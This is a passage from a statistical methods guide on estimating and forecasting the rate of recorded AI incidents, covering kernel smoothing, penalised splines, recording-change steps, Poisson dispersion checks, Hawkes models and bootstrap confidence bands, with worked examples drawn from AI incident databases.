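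Another rule, from Cronie and van Lieshout (2018), *A non-model-based approach to bandwidth selection for kernel estimators*, uses the fact that the expected sum of 1/μ(tᵢ) over all events is the length of the window. A good bandwidth should therefore make the sum of 1/μ̂(tᵢ) close to 30 days in the example. Without edge correction, that happens at about h = 5.5, which brings the burst back. When two reasonable rules give such different results, the analyst should not attach any meaning to the burst.

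Brooks and Marron proved that a bandwidth chosen by cross-validation does as well as the best possible bandwidth when the number of events becomes very large. Their proof assumes that the rate is smooth and that the window is circular, with its end joined to its start so that it has no edges. A change in reporting rules can break the smoothness assumption by making the recorded rate jump.

Rounded dates can also make cross-validation fail. If two incidents share a date, leaving one out doesn't prevent a spike there, because the other still produces one. For the Epanechnikov kernel, the score falls without limit as h approaches zero once the number of same-day pairs exceeds a third of the number of incidents. A Poisson process with dates rounded to the day typically reaches that point at a rate of two incidents every three days. The AI Incident Database (AIID) recorded about one a day in 2025,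 so cross-validation on its raw dates would probably choose a bandwidth of zero. Giving each incident a random time within its day fixes this, and the random draws for rough dates described earlier can be extended to do it.

*Kernel Bandwidth Optimization* (Shimazaki, 2009) offers a free web tool and code that choose a bandwidth from pasted data. The code returns a probability density, which has an area of one, so the analyst has to multiply it by the number of incidents to get a rate. It also defines the bandwidth as the standard deviation of a Gaussian kernel, not the half-width of the window. An Epanechnikov kernel with h = 5 has a standard deviation of 2.2, so entering 5 in Gaussian software smooths more than twice as much.

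### Sparse AI data

Specific kinds of AI incident are often rare even in a large database. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, found 75 self-driving incidents in the AIID over 128 months, an average of 0.59 a month. No month had more than four, and 57% of months had none. A Poisson process with a constant rate of 0.59 would leave 56% of months empty, so the empty months alone are not evidence that the rate changed.

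A one-month bandwidth turns each of these incidents into a peak of 0.75 a month, higher than the long-run average. With a three-month bandwidth, the standard error is still 0.34, more than half the average rate. At twelve months it falls to 0.17, but the smoothing would largely hide a change that lasted only half a year.

Suppose the true rate swings 50% above and below its average over a four-year cycle. By the formulas for bias and variance, the best bandwidth is then about 15 months. This would flatten the swing by roughly a third, to about 0.2 incidents a month either side of the average, with a standard error of 0.15. So even with a well-chosen bandwidth, a threefold difference between the quietest and busiest periods would be barely detectable. For a database recording 30 incidents a month, the best bandwidth for the same cycle would be about seven months, and the cycle would be easy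 to see.

The estimate is least reliable for the newest months. An incident on the last day of the data adds 1.5/h to the edge-corrected estimate for that day, twice what an incident in the middle of the data adds to the estimate for its own day. With a three-month bandwidth, a single crash on the last day would raise the estimated self-driving rate by 0.5 a month, nearly doubling it. Abraham and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they sorted months into phases, partly by the slope over three months. Their series ended in February 2025 with self-driving cars in "Rapid Expansion", but they forecast that the label would revert.

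A wide bandwidth can distort the estimate just as much when counts are large. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience, logged 158 incidents in June 2026 (5.3 a day) and 306 in July (9.9 a day), according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The difference is about seven times its Poisson standard deviation, so the recorded rate almost certainly rose. If earlier months resembled June, an edge-corrected kernel with a 90-day bandwidth would put the rate at the end of July at only 7.6 a day.

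Smoothing also blurs the timing of changes. If the observatory's rate jumped on 1 July, the estimate from a 30-day kernel would start to rise on 1 June, so incidents would appear to increase before whatever caused the jump. An analyst testing the effect of a product launch or a new law should therefore smooth the periods before and after it separately, with an edge correction on each side. The analyst should do the same at dates in the log of recording changes, because a gap in recording lowers the estimate just as a quiet spell does.

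For sparse data, it helps to also draw the curve with half and double the chosen bandwidth. A peak that appears only at half the bandwidth and comes from one or two incidents is probably noise.

### Adaptive bandwidths

A fixed bandwidth can be too wide for a busy period and too narrow for a quiet one in the same series. Adaptive methods use a narrower bandwidth where incidents are dense and a wider one where they are scarce. Under Abramson's square-root rule, the analyst first estimates the rate with a fixed bandwidth. Each incident then gets its own bandwidth, inversely proportional to the square root of the estimated rate at its date, so a rate four times as high halves the bandwidth. *Infill asymptotics and bandwidth selection for kernel estimators of spatial intensity functions* (2019) shows that this rule reduces bias for rates as it does for probability densities.

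In the seven-event example, with a starting bandwidth of h = 5 days, the incident on day 9 gets a bandwidth of 4.1 days and the isolated one on day 20 gets 6.9. The height of the hump at day 20 drops from 0.15 to 0.11 incidents a day. The peak around day 9 becomes sharper, although the cluster there may well be due to chance.

Ahmadi, Constandinou and Bouganis (2018), in *Estimation of neuronal firing rate using Bayesian Adaptive Kernel Smoother (BAKS)*, developed an adaptive method for a single sparse sequence of events. It places a prior distribution on the bandwidth at each moment and updates it from the data. The method outperformed four existing ones on nerve signals, but they had tuned the prior on simulated signals whose true rate they knew. Nobody knows the true rate of AI incidents, so a version for incident databases would depend more heavily on how the simulations were designed.

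Adaptive bandwidths are most useful for a series with many incidents and very different quiet and busy periods. The AIID's deepfake records are a good candidate. Abraham and colleagues counted 296 of them from March 2017 to September 2025, with monthly numbers near zero through 2022 and a surge in 2023. A fixed bandwidth narrow enough to date that surge would turn each earlier case into its own peak. But an adaptive kernel narrows around any cluster, even one that appeared because an editor searched a single country's press, so the analyst should check sharp peaks against the recording log.

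## Estimating the rate with splines

A kernel estimate uses only incident dates, so it cannot easily account for the length of a month, the growth in AI use or the start of a new reporting rule. Splines give a similarly smooth curve inside a regression model, which can include each of these as a separate term.

### Splines and B-splines

A spline is a curve made of polynomial pieces that meet at knots. In *Asymptotic Properties of Penalized Spline Estimators in Concave Extended Linear Models*, Huang and Su (2021) require a spline of degree m to have m − 1 continuous derivatives. The pieces of a cubic spline therefore match in value, slope and curvature at each knot, so the curve looks smooth there. A spline with k knots inside the window has m + k + 1 free coefficients, so a cubic spline with ten knots has 14.

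The usual way to build a spline is to add up B-splines. These are fixed humps, each of which covers only a few neighbouring intervals between knots, and at any moment their heights add up to one. The analyst models the logarithm of the recorded rate as a weighted sum of them:

f(t) = log μ(t) = Σₖ cₖ Bₖ(t)

The data determine the weights cₖ. Since μ(t) is e raised to the power f(t), the rate is positive whatever the weights are.

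The simplest B-splines are tent-shaped, with straight sides. If a year has knots at months 0, 6 and 12, with a tent peaking at each, and the three weights are log 2, log 3 and log 4, then the rate at the knots is 2, 3 and 4 incidents a month. At month 3, the first two tents are each at half their full height, so f, the log of the rate, is the average of log 2 and log 3, and the rate is √6, or about 2.45 a month.

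### The roughness penalty

A spline with many knots can follow individual incidents, much as a kernel with a narrow bandwidth does. To prevent this, the analyst subtracts a penalty for roughness from the log-likelihood and maximises

Σᵢ log μ(tᵢ) − ∫₀ᵀ μ(t) dt − θ ∫₀ᵀ [f″(t)]² dt

Like the bandwidth, the smoothing parameter θ controls how smooth the estimated rate is. When θ is zero, only the knots limit how the spline can bend. When θ is very large, f has to be a straight line, so the rate changes by the same percentage every month.

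Sparse data therefore push this model towards steady growth or decline rather than a constant rate. Schneble and Kauermann (2020), in *Intensity Estimation on Geometric Networks with Penalized Splines*, use a version that penalises differences between neighbouring weights. Penalising changes in those differences pulls the curve towards steady growth or decline. An analyst who doubts that the rate changed at all can more cautiously penalise the differences themselves, which pulls the curve towards a constant rate.

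The number of knots matters much less. Once there are enough, the penalty controls the smoothness and the exact number is unimportant, according to *A note on basis dimension selection in generalized additive modelling* (Pya and Wood, 2016). Schneble and Kauermann varied the knot spacing in simulations and saw no clear effect on the error.

Two common ways to choose θ are cross-validation and restricted maximum likelihood (REML). Cross-validation works much as it does for a bandwidth, but leaves out one month at a time instead of one incident. REML treats the curve's departures from a straight line as random, with θ controlling their variance. It picks the θ that gives the observed counts the highest probability, averaged over all the curves that this variance allows.

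REML is usually safer for incident data. Wood (2011), in *Fast stable REML and ML estimation of semiparametric GLMs*, shows that a common form of cross-validation penalises overfitting only weakly, so its score barely changes when the curve is smoothed too little. Chance variation can then lead to the choice of a very wiggly curve, which sometimes happened in his simulations even when the data contained no pattern. Cross-validation gives better predictions in very large samples, but few AI incident series are that large. REML has a weakness with rare events, because the usual software relies on an approximation that gets worse when expected counts are very low. For a series like the self-driving incidents, with 0.59 a month, a useful check is whether quarterly counts lead to a similar curve.

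Batches of related records can also distort cross-validation. If it leaves out only March, high counts in February and April still predict a high March, so a curve with a bump there scores well even though the bump may come from a single search by one editor. *On Neighbourhood Cross Validation* (Wood, 2024) shows how to leave out each point's neighbours as well, with little extra computation. This works for correlation over short periods, but the Kosovo search added incidents spread over ten months, so leaving out a month or two on each side would not remove its influence.

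### Modelling the rate itself

Some methods write μ(t) itself, rather than its logarithm, as a weighted sum of B-splines. Barrack and Preston do this and constrain the rate to be nonnegative. They prove that finding the best weights is then a convex problem, so any locally best solution is also the best overall. The problem is convex because the integral in the log-likelihood is linear in the weights and the negative logarithm of a linear function is convex.

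The log version is also convex, because its negative log-likelihood is ∫e^f dt − Σf(tᵢ), and it needs no constraint. The choice between the two should depend more on whether effects add or multiply. If a company starts publishing five cases a month regardless of what else happens, the monthly rate rises by five. But recording probability, exposure and harm per use multiply, and taking logarithms turns their product into a sum. The log version therefore suits most incident data better.

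Several methods keep a directly modelled rate from going negative. *Arrival Rate Approximation by Nonnegative Cubic Splines* keeps the rate at zero or above at every moment, and includes a version for event times of limited precision, which would suit incidents dated only to a month. Morgan, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *A Spline-Based Method for Modelling and Generating a Nonhomogeneous Poisson Process*, require every spline weight to be zero or more. This is stricter than necessary, since a spline can stay positive with some negative weights.

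Their main contribution is a method that doesn't require knowing when the rate changes. It uses many evenly spaced knots, penalises the curvature of μ, and chooses the penalty with a score that weighs goodness of fit against the effective number of parameters. They tested it on 500 simulated data sets per setting against two methods that divide time into intervals. When the true rate was smooth and there were 15 days of data, the spline had an average total error of 7.8, compared with 8.8 for a piecewise-quadratic curve and 20.9 for a piecewise-linear one. When the true rate was piecewise linear and the two interval methods had the correct breakpoints, the piecewise-linear method did best, with an error of 4.6 compared with 6.3 for the spline. An analyst who knows when the rate changed can therefore get a better estimate by using those dates than by fitting a spline.

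These tests were easier than estimating the rate of AI incidents because Morgan and colleagues observed at least 15 repetitions of the same daily pattern, while an incident database contains a single run of history. Morgan and colleagues also exclude rates with jumps, which new reporting rules can produce.

Another approach estimates the knots from the data. *Rate-optimal Bayesian intensity smoothing for inhomogeneous Poisson processes* (Belitser, Serra and van Zanten, 2018) places prior distributions on the number of B-splines, the positions of the knots and the weights. Its algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights and adds, removes or moves a knot, which produces many plausible curves. The spread of these curves gives an uncertainty band, and knots can cluster where the rate changes abruptly.

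Belitser and colleagues applied the method to about 2.8 million calls to an American bank's call centre over two months. The AI Incident Database (AIID) has only a few hundred incidents a year, so the priors would have much more influence on where the knots go. The method could still be a useful check on the recording log. If the fitted curves turn sharply at a date the analyst didn't give the model, that is a reason to look for a change in recording around then.

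### Monthly counts and offsets

In practice, the easiest way to fit a spline is to count incidents by month and run a Poisson regression. If month j has dⱼ days and an expected count of mⱼ, the model is

log mⱼ = log dⱼ + f(tⱼ)

The term log dⱼ is an offset, a known quantity whose coefficient is fixed at one. It makes f describe the rate per day, so that a constant rate doesn't appear to fall by 10% every February. In the programming language R, the mgcv package fits this model in one line:

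`gam(count ~ s(month, bs="ps", k=20) + offset(log(days)), family=poisson, method="REML")`

Here `month` numbers the months consecutively, and `k` sets the number of B-splines. The offset should be inside the formula because, according to the R Project documentation, predictions ignore an offset supplied as a separate argument. A forecast meant to be monthly could instead be per day, about 30 times too low.

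The model can also include exposure as an offset, log Eⱼ, where Eⱼ is the amount of AI use in month j. Then f describes recorded incidents per unit of use, or p(t)h(t). In the self-harm case study, recorded cases and conversations both tripled between 2024 and 2025, so f would be flat.

If the exposure figure is a monthly total, such as conversations held, longer months already have higher totals, so the analyst should leave out log dⱼ. If it is an average level, such as daily users, the model needs both offsets.

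An exposure offset assumes that, other things being equal, expected incidents are proportional to use, so doubling the number of conversations doubles the expected number of incidents. This fails if the measure of use misses part of the growth, for example by counting users when each user is also having more conversations. It can also fail if incidents depend on encounters between AI systems, since doubling a robotaxi fleet, for instance, more than doubles the opportunities for the cars to block one another.

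The offset also treats the exposure figures as exact. If conversations had quadrupled instead of tripling, recorded cases per conversation would have fallen by 25%, but the fitted curve would still be flat. An analyst could test for this by entering log exposure as an ordinary covariate and checking whether its coefficient is close to one. But AI use has grown fairly steadily, so a smooth time trend can explain the same growth, and the coefficient estimate will often be too imprecise to help.

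### Entering a recording change as a step

A new reporting rule can change the recorded rate overnight, but a roughness penalty favors fitted curves that change gradually. To allow for a sudden change, the analyst can add a term βz(t) to the log rate, where z is 0 before the rule takes effect and 1 afterwards. This multiplies the rate by e^β from that date onwards. If the rule starts mid-month, the analyst can split that month into two rows, each with its own count and number of days. For a search campaign, z is 1 only for the incident dates that the editor searched.

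Suppose a database records 30 incidents in the six months before a new reporting rule takes effect and 60 in the six months after. The estimated ratio is 60/30, or 2.0. For Poisson counts, the logarithm of the ratio has a standard error of √(1/30 + 1/60), or 0.22. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2e^(−0.44) to 2e^(0.44), about 1.3 to 3.1.

Without the step, a smooth curve would spread the jump over months on both sides of the rule. If the counts are exactly 5 a month before the rule and 10 a month after it, a heavily penalised spline becomes a straight line on the log scale. The fitted rate rises from 4.5 in the first month to 11.5 in the last, and is 6.9 in the month just before the rule and 7.5 in the month just after. A more flexible spline would be steeper in the middle but still start to rise before the rule.

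These counts are only 3.6 times as likely under the step as under the straight line, so they are weak evidence that the change was sudden. The main reason to use the step is the dated entry in the recording log. The choice matters for forecasting, because the step model predicts 120 incidents over the following year, while the straight line, which grows by 9% a month, predicts about 250.

The interval from 1.3 to 3.1 assumes that the rate was constant apart from the step. If the model also allows steady growth, growth could account for some of the difference between the two halves. The best estimate of the step is still 2.0 in this example, but its interval widens to about 0.9 to 4.7, which includes 1, or no change. Regaining the original precision would take nearly four times as many incidents, or almost two years of data on each side of the rule. For the same reason, when the recording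 log has many entries, a model cannot estimate a separate step for each one, so it is better to include only the changes that were probably large.

The step cannot show whether the rule doubled p(t) or a popular new product doubled the number of incidents in the same month. If incidents that the rule does not cover also doubled, the rule is probably not the main cause. Setting z to 1 for the whole period gives a curve as if the new rule had always applied, but this assumes that the entire jump came from recording.

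### A forecast with a bend at 2021

According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), forecasting is established in other safety-critical fields, but work on AI incidents has mostly looked for causes and patterns in past cases. In one exception, which began at an AI forecasting hackathon, a team fitted a Poisson regression to the AIID's annual totals. The model allowed the growth rate to change at 2021 and gave recent years more weight. The median forecast rose from 302 incidents in 2025 to 1,902 in 2030, or about 45% a year.

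The team's headline forecast was a 6- to 11-fold increase in yearly incidents by 2030. They compared the 90% range for that year, about 1,250 to 2,500, with the 2024 total of 215 in their own test data. Measured from the model's median for 2025, the increase is only 4- to 8-fold.

The team chose 2021 because recorded incidents had started to rise faster around then. But the AIID opened to the public in November 2020 and gained its first staff in 2022, so some of the acceleration is probably due to p(t) rather than λ(t).

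A step would raise the level once, to allow for a single improvement in recording. A bend changes the growth rate, and the forecast carries the new rate forward to 2030. If better recording caused part of the bend, the forecast assumes that recording will keep improving at the same pace until then. A step at the launch would not be enough on its own, because recorded incidents grew by another 52% in 2023 and 44% in 2024. But recording effort may also have kept growing, and the annual totals can't be used to separate its effect from a real rise in incidents. The team acknowledged that it was forecasting recorded incidents and that one person had compiled half of the reports.

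So far the model has predicted too few incidents. In tests that used only data from earlier years, it predicted 91 incidents for 2022, 120 for 2023 and 204 for 2024, but the actual totals were 98, 149 and 215. The AI Index has since put the 2025 total at 362, a fifth above the median forecast. The team's 90% ranges contained all three test totals, but only after the team had widened them using those same years. Even without this tuning, three successes would be weak evidence, because ranges that contain the true total only 60% of the time would contain all three in about one case in five.

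### Choosing between kernels and splines

| | Kernel | Penalised spline |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure and other covariates | Needs separate weighting of each incident | Offsets or extra terms in the model |
| Steps at known dates | Smooth each side separately | One extra coefficient per step |
| Edges | Needs a correction | Needs no correction, but is noisy |
| Extrapolation | None | Continues the latest trend |
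| Checking | Possible by hand | Needs software |

Splines and kernel estimators usually give similar curves in the middle of a long series. Huang and Su cite proofs that, in ordinary regression, penalised splines are approximately equivalent to kernel estimators. Schneble and Kauermann found that splines had clearly smaller errors in simulations of events along a road network, but some of that advantage came from the automatic choice of bandwidth for the kernel estimator. With 1,000 events at a constant rate, the chosen bandwidth was tiny and made the kernel curve very rough, while the spline was almost flat.

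Splines have less bias than kernels at the edges. In the earlier example of a rate that rises from 2 to 4 a month over a year, the edge-corrected kernel had an expected value of 3.6 at the end. A spline with a penalty strong enough to make f a straight line has an expected value of about 4.1, much closer to the true rate of 4. But with only 36 incidents, the spline's standard error is about 1.3, compared with 0.9 for the kernel, so the kernel's typical error is still smaller. The spline's lower bias outweighs its larger standard error when there are several hundred incidents.

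A kernel curve ends where the data end. Smoothing splines continue beyond the data in a straight line, as the textbook chapter *Generalized Additive Models* explains. On the log scale, this means that growth or decline continues at a constant percentage rate. Other models extrapolate differently, and the choice of model can matter more than the data. Abraham and colleagues used three models to forecast deepfake incidents over the next 12 months and got 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 a month. The 95% range of the lowest forecast ended at 6 a month and that of the highest began at 12, so neither range reflected the uncertainty about which model to use.

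Kernel estimates are easier to check than spline estimates because anyone with the incident dates and a calculator can reproduce the estimate for a given day and see which incidents produced it. A spline estimate depends on a penalty, a rule for choosing θ and software that fits all the weights together. An analyst can compare its fitted counts with the actual counts month by month, but a good match does not prove that incidents follow a Poisson process. Nelson and Leemis (2020) show that a single series cannot test this assumption unless the cumulative rate is already known.

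For a database with known recording changes, a spline is usually the better main model, and a kernel curve is a useful check. If both account for exposure and recording changes but still differ greatly in the middle of the data, the likely causes are a mistake in the offset, a step at the wrong date or a poor choice of smoothing.

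## Checking the Poisson assumption and stating the uncertainty

The standard errors in the earlier sections assume that recorded incidents follow a Poisson process. If incidents arrive in batches, those standard errors are too small, and an analyst can mistake one batch for a trend. A few checks can detect batching, although none can prove that the process is Poisson.

### Comparing the variance with the mean

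A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, so the first check compares the two across months. The analyst has to remove the fitted trend before comparing them, because a changing rate also raises the variance. In the AI Incident Database (AIID), the rise from about 19 incidents a month in 2024 to 30 in 2025 would make the variance of the 24 monthly counts about 2.2 times their mean, even if the counts within each year were Poisson.

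The usual measure is the Pearson dispersion ratio. For n months with counts Nⱼ and fitted means mⱼ, and a model with q parameters, it is

φ = [1/(n − q)] Σⱼ (Nⱼ − mⱼ)² / mⱼ

For Poisson counts, φ should be close to one, with a standard deviation of about √(2/(n − q)). With n = 24 months and q = 4 parameters, the standard deviation is 0.32, so a φ of 1.5 would be unremarkable, but 2.2 would suggest that the counts aren't Poisson.

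Liu, Kuhl and colleagues (2015) cite a ratio of about 1.5 for arrivals at an Israeli emergency department, after allowing for the day of the week. At a South Korean clinic the ratio was close to 0.5, probably because appointments space patients out. AIID records counted by entry date could show a similarly low ratio if an editor processes about the same number every month.

### Rescaling time

The dispersion ratio ignores when incidents happen within each month. A finer check uses the time-rescaling theorem, which Brown, Barbieri and colleagues (2001) prove with elementary probability in *The Time-Rescaling Theorem and Its Application to Neural Spike Train Data Analysis*. If incidents happen at times t₁, t₂, … and Λ(t) is the true cumulative rate, then the values Λ(t₁), Λ(t₂), … form a Poisson process with a constant rate of one. The transformation stretches busy periods and compresses quiet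 ones. If the rate rises from 2 to 4 incidents a month over a year, half a month has a rescaled length of about 1.0 at the start of the year and 2.0 at the end.

The check takes four steps:

1. Calculate the fitted cumulative rate at each incident date.
2. Subtract neighbouring values to get the rescaled gaps, τ. If the model is right, they are independent and exponential with a mean of one.
3. Convert each gap to z = 1 − e^(−τ), which should be uniform between 0 and 1.
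4. Sort the z values and compare the kth smallest with (k − ½)/n. The largest difference should stay below about 1.36/√n in 95% of cases.

The table applies this to the earlier example of seven incidents in 30 days. The middle columns use a constant rate of 7/30 incidents per day, and the last column uses the kernel curve with a five-day bandwidth, scaled to an area of seven.

| Incident | Cumulative rate | Gap | z | Gap under the kernel curve |
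|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Day 5 | 1.17 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Day 9 | 2.10 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 1.40 |
| Day 11 | 2.57 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| Day 12 | 2.80 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Day 20 | 4.67 | 1.87 | 0.85 | 1.46 |
| Day 26 | 6.07 | 1.40 | 0.75 | 1.01 |

For the constant rate, the largest difference is 0.16, well below the limit of 0.51, but almost any model would pass with so few incidents. The limit falls to 0.23 for 36 incidents and to 0.07 for the 362 that the AIID recorded in 2025.

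The last column shows that a curve that follows the data too closely can pass the check more easily than it should. The kernel curve rises where the incidents are, which evens out the gaps. Their standard deviation falls from 0.58 to 0.41, further from the value of one expected for exponential gaps with a mean of one. The limit of 1.36/√n is therefore too high for any fitted rate. Simulation, described below, gives a better limit.

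Rounded dates cause the opposite problem. At one incident a day, about 37% of incidents share a date with an earlier one in the list and so have a gap of zero. These zeros produce a difference of 0.37, five times the limit for a year of AIID data, even if the process is Poisson. As with cross-validation, the remedy is to give each incident a random time within its day.

*Are Call Center and Hospital Arrivals Well Modeled by Nonhomogeneous Poisson Processes?* describes such a false rejection, caused partly by rounding. The researchers had also chosen intervals over which the rate varied too much and combined weeks with different rates. Their test cuts the data into intervals with a nearly constant rate and checks whether the events in each are spread evenly, so it doesn't require fitting a smooth curve. Nelson and Leemis knew of only one other test designed for a single history, an earlier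 version of the same approach. For incident data, the intervals should not cross a date in the recording log.

### Runs of incidents close together

Comparing sorted z values ignores their original order, so a model can pass even if all the short gaps occur together. A test in *Robust Estimation of Self-Exciting Generalized Linear Models with Application to Neuronal Modeling* (2015) checks for this by converting each z to the matching value of a standard normal distribution and testing whether neighbouring values are correlated. A clearly positive correlation means short gaps tend to follow short gaps.

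Checking the busiest weeks also helps, but chance produces more of them than one might expect. At an average of seven incidents a week, any given week has a 1.3% probability of containing 14 or more, and a year has about a 49% probability of containing at least one such week. A cluster well above 14 is a reason to read the records, which may describe one campaign, duplicate one another or come from a single search.

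These checks probably won't detect the search of Kosovo's press, because the incidents it added are spread over ten months and look like a slightly higher rate. Treating those records as one batch matters more when counting by entry date. If every record were independent, the summer total of 148 would have a standard deviation of √148, or about 12. If the 15 Kosovo records enter or stay out together, the variance is 133 + 15², and the standard deviation is about 19.

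### Dispersion in the AI Incident Database

Abraham and colleagues seem to reach opposite conclusions about self-driving incidents. In their general methods section, they write that self-driving cars and deepfakes severely violated the Poisson assumption, with a variance 12 to 14 times the mean. In their detailed analysis of self-driving cars, however, the monthly counts have a variance of 0.75 and a mean of 0.62, a ratio of 1.2. A negative binomial model, which allows extra variance, had a log-likelihood of −132.39, compared with −132.49 for the Poisson. They concluded that a Poisson process describes this series well.

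The two statements concern different counts. The detailed analysis counts incidents by the date they happened and finds modest dispersion, in contrast to an earlier analysis by report date. The larger figure cannot describe the incident counts, because monthly counts between 0 and 4 with a mean of 0.62 can have a variance of at most 3.4 times the mean. Someone who read only the general section would wrongly conclude that self-driving incidents are far from Poisson.

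Counting articles explains most of the gap. Suppose that incidents are Poisson with mean m a month and that each produces R articles in the same month. The monthly number of articles then has mean m E[R] and variance m E[R²], so the ratio is

E[R²] / E[R] = E[R] + Var(R) / E[R]

The 75 self-driving incidents had 565 reports, or about 7.5 each. Even if the incidents were perfectly Poisson and each received exactly 7.5 reports, the variance-to-mean ratio of report counts would be 7.5. If the number of reports per incident had a standard deviation of 6.5, the ratio would be 13. Reports about one incident can appear over several months, which lowers the ratio for monthly counts.

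The choice of date also reversed the trend. Self-driving incidents declined when counted by report date but rose by 44% about every 37 months when counted by incident date.

This growth explains part of the remaining dispersion. It would add roughly 0.05 to the variance of otherwise Poisson counts, which leaves a variance-to-mean ratio of about 1.1. With 128 months, chance alone gives that ratio a standard deviation of 0.125. The paper's AIC, which adds two points for each extra parameter, is 0.18 lower for the negative binomial than for the Poisson, but it appears to leave out the negative binomial's dispersion parameter. Including it would make the Poisson's AIC lower by 1.8.

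Deepfake incident counts are overdispersed. The dispersion ratio was 1.85 after Abraham and colleagues accounted for a trend, the availability of deepfake software, and public interest. That is about six standard deviations above one, the value expected under a Poisson model. Their correction for late reports may have added to the overdispersion. They multiplied the newest month's count by as much as five, and multiplying a Poisson count by five makes its variance five times its mean. Analysts should check dispersion on unadjusted counts and leave out the newest months.

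### Models for extra variation

When a check fails, the first step is to look for duplicates, batches and recording changes missing from the model. If extra variation remains, the simplest remedy is a quasi-Poisson model, which keeps the fitted curve but multiplies every standard error by √φ. In the earlier example, where incidents doubled from 30 to 60 after a new reporting rule, a φ of 1.85 widens the interval for the ratio from 1.3–3.1 to 1.1–3.6. *Count data modeling and forecasting of malaria incidence* (2026) notes that a Poisson model can describe the mean well but understate the variance, which makes its significance tests invalid.

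A negative binomial model adds an explanation for the extra variance. *Bayesian Node Edge Modeling of Road Crashes in Central Bogotá* (2026) derives it by multiplying each expected count m by a random factor from a gamma distribution with mean one. If the factor has variance α, the count has

variance = m + αm²

The first term is ordinary Poisson variation and the second comes from the changing rate. The dispersion ratio is therefore 1 + αm, which rises with the number of incidents. If the rate varies from month to month with a standard deviation of 30% of its mean, α is 0.09. The ratio is then 1.06 at 0.62 incidents a month, too close to 1 for the difference to be detected, but 3.7 at 30 a month. Self-driving incidents pass the check, but this is little evidence that the AIID as a whole would.

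Replacing `family=poisson` with `family=nb()` in the earlier mgcv model switches it to a negative binomial and estimates the dispersion from the data. Setting the dispersion parameter α by hand is riskier. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues found that α = 0.5 had the highest log-likelihood (−151.2), but they used α = 1.5 (−163.5) to preserve structure for a later step that looked for sudden changes. With that value the Pearson ratio fell to 0.48, so their standard errors were somewhat too large.

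The negative binomial model treats each month's random factor as independent, but busy periods for journalists or fraudsters may last more than one month. A Cox process allows for this by making the whole rate curve random, with incidents following a Poisson process given that curve. *Modeling Daily Arrivals to a Telephone Call Center* develops models of this general kind because calls had both extra variance and correlated counts in different parts of the same day. With only one history, an analyst cannot tell whether a change in the rate was random or part of a fixed curve. The choice between a random and a fixed curve affects forecasts most, because a random rate can also change unpredictably in the future, which widens the forecast range.

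A Hawkes process makes each event raise the rate of further events for a while. With an exponential decay, the rate given the past is

ν(t) + Σ ηδ e^(−δ(t − tᵢ)), summed over all incidents before t

Here ν(t) is the background rate, η is the average number of further incidents that each incident directly triggers, and 1/δ is the average delay before they occur. Ko, Zhang and Holbrook (2026), in *Scaling Hawkes Processes*, fitted a version of this model to 412,376 acts of gun violence in the United States. For incidents dated only to the day, a discrete-time version like the one in *Bayesian spatiotemporal modelling of political violence and conflict events* (2024) is more suitable.

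When the delays are short compared with a month, a Hawkes process with a steady background has a dispersion ratio of about 1/(1 − η)². If triggering were the only reason for the deepfake ratio of 1.85, η would be 0.26, so earlier incidents would have triggered about a quarter of all cases. An analyst who holds the background rate ν constant while AI use grows will attribute some of the resulting growth in incidents to triggering.

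Small data sets rarely support a Hawkes model. Utkarsh, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A new method for augmenting short time series*, simulated short series in which events triggered others, and the Poisson model often still had the better AIC. Pooling ten similar series of 30 events made the choice between models clear, which was not possible with a single series. Abraham and colleagues considered Hawkes models for AI incidents but judged their data too sparse.

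### Copycats and follow-up journalism

Even with enough data, a Hawkes model cannot show why one recorded incident leads to others. Suppose a deepfake scam makes headlines and the database then gains ten similar cases. Fraudsters may have copied the scam, which raises λ(t), or journalists may have started looking for similar cases, which raises p(t). Either would produce a cluster of recorded incidents after the first, and the fitted η could be the same.

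The timing of incidents in a cluster can help show whether copying or follow-up journalism caused it. Copying can only cause incidents after the original, but a journalist who starts looking will also find older ones. If recorded incidents increase both before and after the date of a famous case, and the earlier ones were first reported after it, then follow-up journalism explains at least part of the increase. An increase only after the case could have either cause, because public attention also makes new incidents more likely to be reported.

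Details in the reports, such as a reused script or the same fake video, can help too. For self-driving cars, an analyst can also use official collision records, but most kinds of AI incident have no such independent count.

### Intervals and bootstrap bands

The simplest interval is for the rate at a single time. Snethlage (2018), in *Is Bootstrap Really Helpful in Point Process Statistics?*, recommends counting the incidents in a window around that time and using a standard interval for a Poisson mean. In the seven-incident example, the window from day 5 to day 15 contains four incidents. The exact 95% interval for a count of four is 1.09 to 10.24. Dividing by the window's ten days gives a 95% interval for the rate of 0.11 to 1.02 incidents a day. Unlike the earlier kernel interval, this one cannot fall below zero. It assumes that the rate is roughly linear within the window.

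Such intervals are pointwise, meaning each has a 95% chance of containing the rate at its own time. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 12 monthly intervals misses the true rate is 46%. An analyst who scans a whole curve for unusual months therefore needs a wider, simultaneous band.

Cowling, Hall and Phillips developed bootstrap bands for Poisson rates in 1996. One version, as Snethlage sets it out, works like this:

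1. Draw a new total n* from a Poisson distribution with mean n, the actual number of incidents.
2. Draw n* dates at random from the actual dates, with replacement.
3. Estimate the curve μ̂*(t) from these dates and calculate T*(t) = [μ̂*(t) − μ̂(t)] / √μ̂*(t).
4. Repeat many times and find the value c that |T*(t)| stays below in 95% of the samples.
5. Draw the interval μ̂(t) ± c√μ̂(t), replacing a negative lower end with zero.

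For a simultaneous band, the analyst records the largest |T*(t)| over the whole period in each sample and finds c from those values.

Snethlage objects that step 4 is unnecessary because the resampled count in any window has a known Poisson distribution. This is a good argument against bootstrapping the rate at a single time with a fixed bandwidth, but bootstrap samples are still useful for a simultaneous band, where the estimates at different times depend on one another.

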